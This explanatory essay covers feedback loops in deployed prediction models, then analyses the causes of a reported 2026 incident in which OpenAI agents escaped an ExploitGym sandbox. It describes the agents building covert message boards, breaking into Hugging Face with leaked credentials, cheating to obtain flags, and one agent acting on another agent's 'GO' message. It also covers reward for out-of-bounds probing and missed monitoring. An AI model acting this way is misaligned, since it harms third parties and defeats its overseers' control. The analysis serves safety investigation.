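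*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful model can score better once doctors start to use it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to spare some patients near the end of life the side effects of radiotherapy. It gives radiotherapy only to those whom a model expects to live longest, which means patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

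Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and that 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When the centre treated everyone, half of all patients survived six months. With the model, only 40% do. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. This model's AUC rises because all the extra deaths are among patients it had ranked lower.

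A falling AUC can be good news for the opposite reason. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting, where the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
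| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

A rise in AUC alone therefore doesn't show whether patients gained or lost. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a diagnostic tool.

Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. A model must therefore lose its calibration whether it improves treatment or makes it worse, so the loss alone doesn't show which happened.

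A change in the patients can have the same effect. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of a sepsis score that increasingly overestimated risk during the Covid pandemic. Either successful treatment of the patients it flagged or a different mix of patients could produce that pattern.

### Stable points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply a general theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, and they ask what happens when people keep retraining a model on data that its own use has changed. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear when people use that model, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of its error on one case Z. A model is at a stable point, θ_PS, if:

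θ_PS = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

In words, no other model would fit the data produced by this model's use any better, so retraining returns the same model.

Their example is a coin with a mark X, which is either +1 or −1. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the toss. The model predicts ½ + θX. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. A model trained before anyone uses it has θ = 0.2. Once it is in use, retraining raises θ to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, then to 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. The stable model gives a coin marked +1 a 75% chance of heads, and 75% of those coins land heads. Someone monitoring the model would find no error, although only 70% would have landed heads without it.

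The stable model doesn't have the lowest error after deployment. A model with θ = 0.33 predicts 83% heads for these coins, and 77% land heads. Although that looks worse, its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because using it makes the tosses more predictable. This matters in medicine, where the aim is to improve outcomes rather than make them more predictable.

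A stable model can also be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model, when each is tested on the data its own use produces. In a medical example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and doctors adjust treatment to the predicted risk. A score of 30% could be stable if it leads doctors to give a mild treatment that leaves the patient with a 30% risk. The prediction would be accurate, even though the patient may have needed the full treatment.

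Retraining may also fail to settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that it converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to a change in the model and the loss curves steeply enough around its minimum. Convergence is not guaranteed if these conditions fail.

A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows how slowly a feedback loop can bias a model. A recommendation system's decisions made users 20% more or less likely to click. The model started without bias, but after repeated retraining it settled at about 10,000 steps, with predictions about 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for another, measured against their real interests. The model was predicting clicks, which its own recommendations had shifted, so checking its predictions against clicks would not have revealed the error.

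### A test with random noise

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes a test that can detect a feedback loop without anyone knowing how the loop works. In the paper's example, a search engine uses a model to predict whether a result is news. The model has learned that news gets many clicks. If the search engine features results the model rates as news, those results get more clicks, so the model rates them higher still. Engineers who suspected this loop could switch off the featuring for some searches and compare. But when many predictors feed into one another, engineers can't list every possible loop in advance.

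Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's doesn't help, because a news page will probably still be a news page tomorrow. The test therefore adds a small random number to each prediction:

1. Compute today's prediction for each page, add random noise, publish the result and record the noise.
2. Compute tomorrow's prediction for the same page, and subtract the value that today's prediction, without the noise, would lead one to expect.
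3. Fit a straight line that relates what is left to the noise.

The noise came from a random number generator, so it is unrelated to trends, seasons or the pages themselves. If tomorrow's predictions depend on the noise, publishing the predictions must have changed something the model later used as input. The slope of the line, β, estimates how much a prediction rises for each unit added to the previous one.

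The number of observations needed depends on the size of the noise. If σ_ν is the standard deviation of the noise and σ_r is that of the values left after step 2, a formula in the paper implies that the slope has a standard error of about σ_r / (σ_ν √n). With the same significance and power as in the calculation for Claude's routing error, this gives:

n ≈ 7.84 × σ_r² / (β² σ_ν²)

Suppose predictions are probabilities, the true slope is 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 (half a percentage point) and the remaining spread is 0.05. The test then needs about 19,600 observations. Doubling the noise reduces this to 4,900 but makes each published prediction less accurate. If predictions vary between pages with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the engineers skip the subtraction in step 2, the test needs about 314,000 observations.

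Even a slope of 0.2 has effects that accumulate. Suppose a lasting change in page design adds 4 percentage points to a prediction in every period. Feedback adds another 0.8 points in the next period, then 0.16, and so on, until the prediction is 5 points higher. The loop has amplified the change by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, as it did with the coin's bias. A slope of 0.9 would amplify it ten times. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives the general condition that repeated updating settles if the response to any change is smaller than the change by at least some fixed proportion. With a constant slope of 1 or more, the effect would keep growing.

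### The search-engine pilot

Wager and colleagues tried the test on a classifier that a search engine already used. The engineers were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this might create harmful feedback loops. The pilot used about 100,000 records from past logs, not live traffic. Half were used to fit the classifier and half to simulate feedback.

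The researchers created the feedback themselves with about half a dozen rules. Under these rules, a certain feature of a case rose by a random amount in the next period if it was already high and the published prediction was above 50%. They simulated five periods and added noise that would typically move a prediction of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points.

The test roughly recovered the shape of the planted feedback. This is encouraging because the rules broke one of the method's assumptions, that feedback depends only on the published prediction. But the researchers had told the software to allow for a sudden jump at 50%, where they expected one. The average feedback was well within the classifier's ordinary noise, so the test could detect a loop before it became a practical problem. The pilot doesn't show whether the search engine had a real loop.

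In separate simulations, the method also gave accurate results when there was no feedback. It was less precise for high predictions, because the simulated data contained few of them. A company could have the same difficulty with rare but important cases.

### Retraining a hospital risk score

A hospital can create a feedback loop by retraining a risk score that works well. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of a complication and treatment halves that risk. The hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, and each year it retrains the model on the previous year's patients.

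| Year | Predicted risk | Treatment | Patients with the complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | No | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 15% |
| 4 | 15% | No | 30% |

Each version of the model is accurate for the patients it learned from but wrong about the patients it is used on. The predictions never stabilize, because a prediction above 20% leads to a rate of 15% and any lower prediction leads to a rate of 30%. With 1,000 such patients a year, each year without treatment results in 150 extra complications.

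Training the model on all past years slows the cycle but doesn't stop it. If the data start with one year before the model existed and every year counts equally, the predicted risk falls from 30% to 22.5% and then to 20%, so the hospital stops treating these patients in the third year. After that, it treats them in two years out of three.

The noise test would probably miss this loop. Noise of half a percentage point would almost never move a prediction from 30% to below the 20% threshold, so it would hardly ever change a patient's treatment. Wager and colleagues' basic version of the test also compares successive predictions for the same case by a fixed model. In the hospital, most of next year's patients will be new, and the loop affects them through a retrained model used for everyone.

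In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-fulfilling version of the retraining loop. They used about 31,000 intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which roughly 10% of patients had died. Whenever their model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die and the simulated clinician trusted it, they changed the record to a death, as if the patient had received only palliative care. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

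With full trust in the model, the false positive rate (the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die) kept rising over about 50 updates, while the AUC hardly changed. The researchers reset the model's threshold after every update to bring the rate back to 20%, but this failed because the records they used to set it already counted some false alarms as deaths.

Common advice about updating also failed. Without the loop, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) did better when the researchers updated it every year than when they never did, but the loop reversed this result. Refitting only on the past year's data was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new record system. The false positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians followed the model only some of the time.

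Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. In a real hospital, few false alarms would lead to a death, and doctors would notice some of the errors. The simulation still shows that AUC and threshold adjustments can both fail to reveal a serious loop.

The same group's later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), reports that many learning techniques could not handle records corrupted in this way. Eventually a model may predict its own earlier outputs instead of the patients' outcomes. Loops can also link different models. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* summarises a simulation study from Mount Sinai, in which retraining a model could improve its performance at first and then worsen it. The article adds that a sepsis model that prevents deaths also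 changes the data for any later model that predicts deaths.

### Tests for drift

Engineers already use automated tests for drift, a change over time in the data a model receives. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) checked whether two of these tests could detect a simulated feedback loop. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error rate increases, missed the loop in every scenario because the feedback often made the predictions more accurate. ADWIN, which looks for changes in the data, detected all but the weakest feedback when a model was driving the loop. But it raises the same alarm for a loop as for a new kind of customer, so someone still has to find the cause.

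CheckerBoard, a test devised by Gower-Winter and colleagues, replaces some of a model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, it might label loan applicants below some income level as "approve" and the others as "reject", then swap the labels after a set number of cases. If approvals attract more applications from similar people, the share of low-income applicants should rise while they are being approved and fall while they are being rejected. Changes with other causes would match the swaps only by coincidence.

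CheckerBoard detected nearly all but the weakest feedback that the researchers added to data on loans and drinking water. It found none in credit-card data, where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Without feedback, between 0% and 20% of runs gave a false alarm, although the researchers had set the significance threshold at 1%. The test also worked less well when more of the cases went to a model that was driving its own loop. Once a loop settles at a stable point, the data stop changing, so a drift test has little to detect. The researchers had no real data with a known loop, so nobody knows how well the test would work in practice.

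Adam and colleagues propose a simpler test that compares a model's true positive rate before and after deployment. That rate is the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted, and it rises if false alarms turn into deaths. In their simulations, the test needed between 20 and 440 new records to detect a feedback loop, but they had shuffled the records so that nothing else changed over time. In a real hospital, a new ward or a bad flu season could also change the rate.

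### Comparison groups

Randomisation deals with such other changes because they affect both groups. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes one method, which is to assign predictions at random and use a standard statistical test, such as a chi-squared test, to check whether the outcomes differ. Existing records aren't enough to show whether predictions affect outcomes, because a doctor or an earlier model based the predictions on facts about the patients that also affect their outcomes.

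In the invented hospital, where complication rates are 30% without treatment and 15% with it, this test would need about 118 patients per group to detect the difference. That is far fewer than the 19,600 observations in the noise example, because a random label changes a patient's treatment completely. The test also requires deliberately giving some patients a label the hospital believes is wrong.

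Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some clinicians get the model and others don't. This shows whether patients do better when doctors use the model, which is the most important question. It also meets an objection from Adam and colleagues, who argue that clinicians would lose trust in a system that gave random answers about similar patients. In a cluster trial, each clinician sees either the model's normal predictions or none.

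Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose retraining the model only on a holdout set of patients. The hospital would choose these patients at random, calculate no score for them and give them the best care available without one. Each new model would then keep estimating the risk that patients would have without the score. Most patients who received a score and went untreated did so because their scores were low, so the hospital can't use them instead.

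| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Control over published predictions and many observations | Effects that appear only after a large change in a prediction, or that spread through retraining |
| Randomised groups | Permission to withhold or change predictions, and records of each patient's group | Effects that spread between groups, and rare harms in small groups |
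| Simulation | A realistic rule for how people respond to predictions | Any response that the rule leaves out |
| Ordinary drift tests | A steady stream of data | Whether the model caused the change, and loops that have settled |
| CheckerBoard | Permission to give some wrong predictions | Loops involving rare outcomes, and loops that have settled |

A search company can usually begin with the noise test, since slightly misjudging a news page does little harm. A simulation is an inexpensive way for a hospital to find out whether a loop could be serious, but only a randomised group can show how its doctors and patients respond.

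### The cost of withholding a prediction

A holdout set can harm the people in it. If the invented hospital leaves 118 patients untreated, about 18 more of them will have the complication than if they were treated. The hospital would learn with about 99% certainty that their untreated risk is above its 20% threshold. Retraining without a holdout set, however, leads to 150 extra complications per 1,000 patients every second year.

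This is essentially Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' ethical argument. They concede that a holdout set "appears ethically tenuous", but reply that it confines the harm from inaccurate predictions to a limited number of people, whereas the alternatives spread inaccuracy across everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) for a population of N people, so a population 1,000 times as large would have only about 100 times the harm.

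They illustrate the method with ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors don't prescribe it to everyone. If researchers refitted the score on women who took aspirin because of a high score, the new version could seriously underestimate their risk. But women in a holdout set would be less likely to get aspirin when they need it, and so more likely to develop pre-eclampsia.

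The objection to this is that a lower total doesn't compensate the patients who go without the score. It is strongest for a score like ASPRE, which trials have shown to be useful. It is weaker for a new model that no trial has tested, because nobody knows whether patients will do better with it or without it. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, the patients whose doctors did not use the model would have lived longer.

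Some hospitals may not need to withhold predictions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. The comparison suits a model that detects existing disease, because predicting a tumour doesn't create or remove it. It doesn't help with a model that predicts complications, which treatment may prevent.

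A hospital can also adjust for treatment if it has recorded who received it. In the invented example, the hospital's own records aren't enough, because in years when it uses the 30% prediction it treats every patient in the group and has no untreated patients for comparison. If an earlier trial has shown that treatment halves the risk, the hospital can double the observed 15% to recover the 30% risk without treatment, and it doesn't have to leave anyone untreated. This works only if the treatment is as effective for these patients as it was for those in the trial.

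## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026: how the causes were traced

After OpenAI learned that its own agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it had to look through old training records for a feedback loop. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

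Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI calls IM1 and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers use with more safeguards, also took part. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the fullest account of the causes. OpenAI's shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes some of the agents' reasoning.

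### From a missing file to a break-in

The sandbox had a deliberate opening that let agents install software packages through Artifactory, an internal service that fetched the packages from the internet. The agents used this service as a message board and later exploited flaws in it to get online themselves.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Got stuck on blocked training tasks and left the first notes for one another | Nothing reported |
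| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the service during ExploitGym | Nothing reported |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders investigated an alert and linked it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
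| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Got online again and built a new message board | Evaluations had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing reported |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to start shutting ExploitGym down |
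| 20 July | | Staff linked the agents to Hugging Face |

Agents left the first notes during training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the Google Drive files it needed because OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent tried to reach the files through the package service, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking others to upload it, although it thought a reply was unlikely. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

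OpenAI begins its narrative with the spreadsheet, but its list of key events begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the service. As Leveson argues, someone can always add an earlier event. The records also leave some doubt about how much the message board mattered at first. OpenAI says that agents got online on 26 May partly by using information from the board, but its list includes no explicit exchange of the technique until a month later.

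The board's role is much clearer by July. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, and it posted them on the board for the other agents. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

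### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did, through a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security signals. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents but could not tell which model they ran on.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on their own machines, and did in hours work that would usually have taken days.

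Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of a later timeline, in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face could do this because it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents used as a base. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of those actions took place on 11 July.

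Hugging Face inferred from these records that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test. This supports the inference that the test led to the attack, but it doesn't show what the agents were looking for in the files.

Hugging Face wrote that it had fixed the "root vulnerability" by closing the weak points in its dataset processing. "Root" is a reasonable word for Hugging Face to use, because the repair stops any attacker from getting in the same way. It would be a poor choice for OpenAI, which needed to prevent a different kind of recurrence, because its agents could still have looked for another company to attack.

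Neither company knew at first that they were investigating the same event. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, while following up its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. These three matches between separately collected records make the link between the two investigations very secure.

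### Test design: unsolved tasks and long runs

OpenAI identified causes in test design, training, infrastructure and organisation. Its clearest figures are about test design. Before the incident, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

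Some of the 198 tasks may have no solution, as ExploitGym's creators had warned. An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating, and IM1 rarely gave up. But these figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time, because an agent that solves its task quickly stops, while one that is stuck keeps working and has longer to come across the board.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the board at higher reasoning effort, a setting for how much text a model may produce while it works. This comparison is closer to an experiment because OpenAI chose the settings. It is good evidence about effort if agents at every setting had a similar mix of tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report whether they did. To test the effect of impossible tasks alone, OpenAI could rerun the evaluation without the 198 impossible tasks, or keep them and tell agents that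 they may report a task as broken, but it reports neither test.

A mistaken belief about the scoring helps to explain why the agents went on with the attack on Hugging Face. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that it was supposed to reach by exploiting a particular flaw. OpenAI found that most agents already had their flag by cheating. But after reading ExploitGym's paper and code online, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not improve their scores. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

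OpenAI changed and retested only one part of the test's design, the lighter safeguards. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. When the model runs with the system prompt and harness (the surrounding software) from one of OpenAI's products, the rate "can drop over 100x".

This is the best causal evidence OpenAI has published on the incident, but it is preliminary. The prompt and the harness changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. "Can drop" also suggests the best result rather than a typical one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the prompt it gave the agents in July. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without that prompt.

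A hundredfold drop in each agent's chance of finding a way out can also reduce the chance of an incident by much less when there are many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each have an independent 10% chance of finding a way out. At least one is practically certain to succeed. If better instructions cut each agent's chance to 0.1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). If the agents share a message board, one success may be enough, because that agent can tell the rest.

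### Training: how out-of-bounds behaviour earned reward

OpenAI searched its training records for earlier signs of the same behaviour and found agents that had earned reward for it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It used a weakness in the set-up to reach the hidden original, copied it, and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time that way, and also earned reward.

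Broken tasks are especially good at teaching this. In one common form of reinforcement learning, training makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the average for the same task. The figures below are invented, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

| | Attempts | Passes | Average reward | Difference from the task's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, intended method | 98 | 60 | 0.61 | +0.002 |
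| Solvable task, workaround | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Broken task, intended method | 98 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Broken task, workaround | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.49 |

The workaround succeeds half the time in both tasks. Training slightly discourages it on the solvable task, where the intended method does better, but strongly encourages it on the broken task, where no other method ever passes. OpenAI says it tries to repair broken training tasks but that the scale of its runs makes it hard to catch them all.

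OpenAI published curves from a training run that contributed to IM1. As training went on, agents probed their surroundings beyond the limits of their task more often. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI drew the curve for serious cases on an enlarged vertical scale, so readers can't judge from its steepness how common they were.

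The curves leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the cause. The curve for probing covers only "some part of training", and OpenAI doesn't say how it chose that part. The text gives neither the rates nor the share of flagged cases that were false alarms. The false-alarm share matters because OpenAI found the cases using language models that it had improved, with hindsight, to catch more of the behaviour seen in the incident.

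There is also no comparison run in which probing was not rewarded, so the rise could have other causes. For example, agents might have worked for longer in later stages of training and so had more chances to probe. The rewarded examples make reinforcement the most likely explanation, but OpenAI is right to say only that it "may have contributed" to IM1's behaviour in the test.

The message board adds a second route for the feedback. Agents left notes in the package service, and agents in other runs read them and behaved differently as a result. If that behaviour earned reward, training made the model more likely to look for notes and write its own. OpenAI confirms that it trained the July agents' model while the first board and the unintended internet access existed, but it doesn't report how much reward the model earned through either.

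The outage early in July interrupted only part of this loop. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, the old notes disappeared, but whatever the model had learned in training remained. IM1 agents had a new board by 8 July, which fits the idea that training had taught them to look for one. This doesn't prove it, because the agents in May had thought of using a board without an earlier one to learn from. OpenAI could test this by giving the same tasks and an empty service to IM1 and to a version saved before the first notes appeared. It kept copies of the affected models in restricted storage but reports no such test.

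OpenAI also believes that the agents' habit of communicating began in teamwork training, where they learn to share work through an official tool. Willingness to follow other agents led one agent to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face. It had hesitated because the task did not cover outside companies, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Researchers could test the effect of that message by deleting it and rerunning the agent from that point, as with other failed runs.

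### Infrastructure: a shared service with several flaws

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet directly. The agent then reached it through the package service. The controls depended on this service, which every agent could use and which had its own connection to the outside.

For convenience, OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for this service. Agents needed only these credentials to build the first message board and didn't exploit any flaw, so the shared credentials contributed to that board. OpenAI removed them after the outage, but the agents built the second board without logging in at all. The credentials therefore can't have been necessary for the July breach in the same way.

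OpenAI closed the flaw in the service that had given agents administrator access in June, and within days they were online through another. In a fault tree, these flaws would sit under an OR gate, since either was enough. The connection between the agents and the service would belong to every cut set, so it is a better candidate for a root cause than any single flaw, even though each flaw was new to OpenAI and the connection was part of the design.

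Conditions outside OpenAI contributed too. Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public, and Hugging Face's servers would run commands hidden in a dataset. The agents' base outside OpenAI was a CyberGym application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login.

### Organisation: warnings that did not reach the leaders

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the problem at least three times before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and recognised the improvised board and the use of the package service to move through the network. On 5 July, other staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service.

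Even so, OpenAI writes that the existence of the board and the importance of the communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents on 5 and 6 July. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier. People in the company had the information, as they had at Uber before the Tempe crash, but it hadn't reached those who decided what to do.

OpenAI says that a team "observed" the activity in May, which was the first warning, but doesn't say whether anyone passed this on. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writing that a team saw the message board on several occasions and decided not to interfere, stop work or tell its superiors. OpenAI's account of 27 June partly supports this, since on-call staff did advise against stopping, but its account of May doesn't show whether anyone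 made a decision. As with the early signs of GPT-4o's flattery, the right repair depends on whether the team recognised the danger. If it did and carried on, OpenAI needed rules that take the choice away from that team.

OpenAI conceded more in its post than in the technical report it published the same day. The report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post says they "should have".

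The effect of an earlier response is harder to judge. If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, repaired the flaw it knew about and started again, agents would probably have found another, as they did in July. Stopping would have helped only if it had led someone to ask why agents were building message boards. Acting on the warning in May might have achieved more, because IM1's training was still under way or about to begin. A team that understood the observation could have withheld reward from the behaviour or kept the agents apart.

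OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made that estimate already knowing what to look for, and an alert might not have prevented the breach, since people investigated the alert of 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI says it was already monitoring many of its most advanced training runs, but it doesn't say whether those included the runs in which the first board appeared.

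### Grading the causal claims

OpenAI's main claims differ a good deal in how well it has tested them:

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter safeguards made attacks on infrastructure more likely | New runs with a product's prompt and harness | Tested by rerun |
| Current monitors would have raised the alarm in time | OpenAI's retrospective check of its monitors | Tested on old records for the alarm; inferred for the response |
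| Unsolved tasks drew agents to the board | 22% of tasks, 93% of those discussed | Supported by correlation |
| More reasoning made agents likelier to join | Participation at different settings | Supported by correlation |
| Reward made probing more common in training | A rising curve and individual rewarded cases | Supported by correlation |
| This training shaped IM1's behaviour in July | Similar behaviour in training and in the test | Inferred |
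| Training in teamwork led to unauthorised communication | OpenAI's interpretation of its records | Inferred |
| Messages from other agents overcame an agent's hesitation | Reasoning before and after a message | Inferred |
| The package service gave agents their way out | A direct attempt failed, then one through the service succeeded | Inferred from logs |
| Missed warnings allowed the breach | The order of events | Inferred |

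An inferred claim can still be very likely. The logs record each step of the escape, so nobody needs to rerun it to accept that agents got out through the package service. The logs can't support the claims about training in the same way, because those claims concern what would have happened with a different reward.

### A rare confluence or a general failure

OpenAI has broadened its explanation since July. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and went to extremes for "a rather narrow testing goal". By August it had added rewards in training, missing monitors and poor escalation to the explanation. It now describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that led agents away from their goals.

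The best evidence for this view is that the behaviour depended strongly on conditions, whereas a model with a general drive to break rules would presumably have behaved more consistently. The tasks under discussion came overwhelmingly from the unsolved 22%, agents with less reasoning effort took part less often, and a product's prompt and harness could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. Some agents also refused to join. One read on the board about the break-in, called it "clearly unethical" and left.

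Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". The critics' central point is that the behaviour began during training. According to OODA Loop's *What Happened*, which reposts the argument, models still in training created a board to share ways of hacking and cheating "and were trained on that basis". Willison (2026) also drew attention to this after OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, where OpenAI dated the start of the training run to 7 May. An attack on the wrong target in a cyber test might be an overzealous attempt at the task, since the test asks the model to attack something, but that would not explain hacking during a spreadsheet task.

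OpenAI's own records contain more evidence for the critics. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload used exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face and set up a relay there to reach other sites. OpenAI has found no connection with the July breach, which means that similar behaviour arose separately. One of the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, though with different later training, and was neither IM1 nor GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it was helped by material that earlier agents had left behind.

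The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These incidents show that such behaviour isn't confined to one company or one test, but, like other collections of incidents, they don't show how common it is.

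The weakest part of OpenAI's description is its claim that this combination of conditions was rare. The company trained IM1 to be persistent, and it says that broken tasks are hard to avoid in large training runs. Agents set up a message board in May and again two days after OpenAI rebuilt the service. Each condition was therefore either deliberate or recurrent. The combination may be unusual in any single run and still be likely to occur somewhere among the company's millions of runs.

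The critics have a strong case that agents overstep when they cannot finish a task in the intended way, but a weaker one that they disregard limits in general. In OpenAI's training, agents in that position sometimes went beyond the task's limits, earned reward for it and did so more often as training continued. This alignment failure occurred in ordinary work, not only in cyber tests. It does not show whether the same agents respect limits when a task is solvable and time is short. OpenAI could answer much of that question by publishing how often they overstepped on such tasks.

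## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach: evidence and access

Three outside researchers also examined OpenAI's records of the breach: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, spent six days in its offices over three visits, and published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

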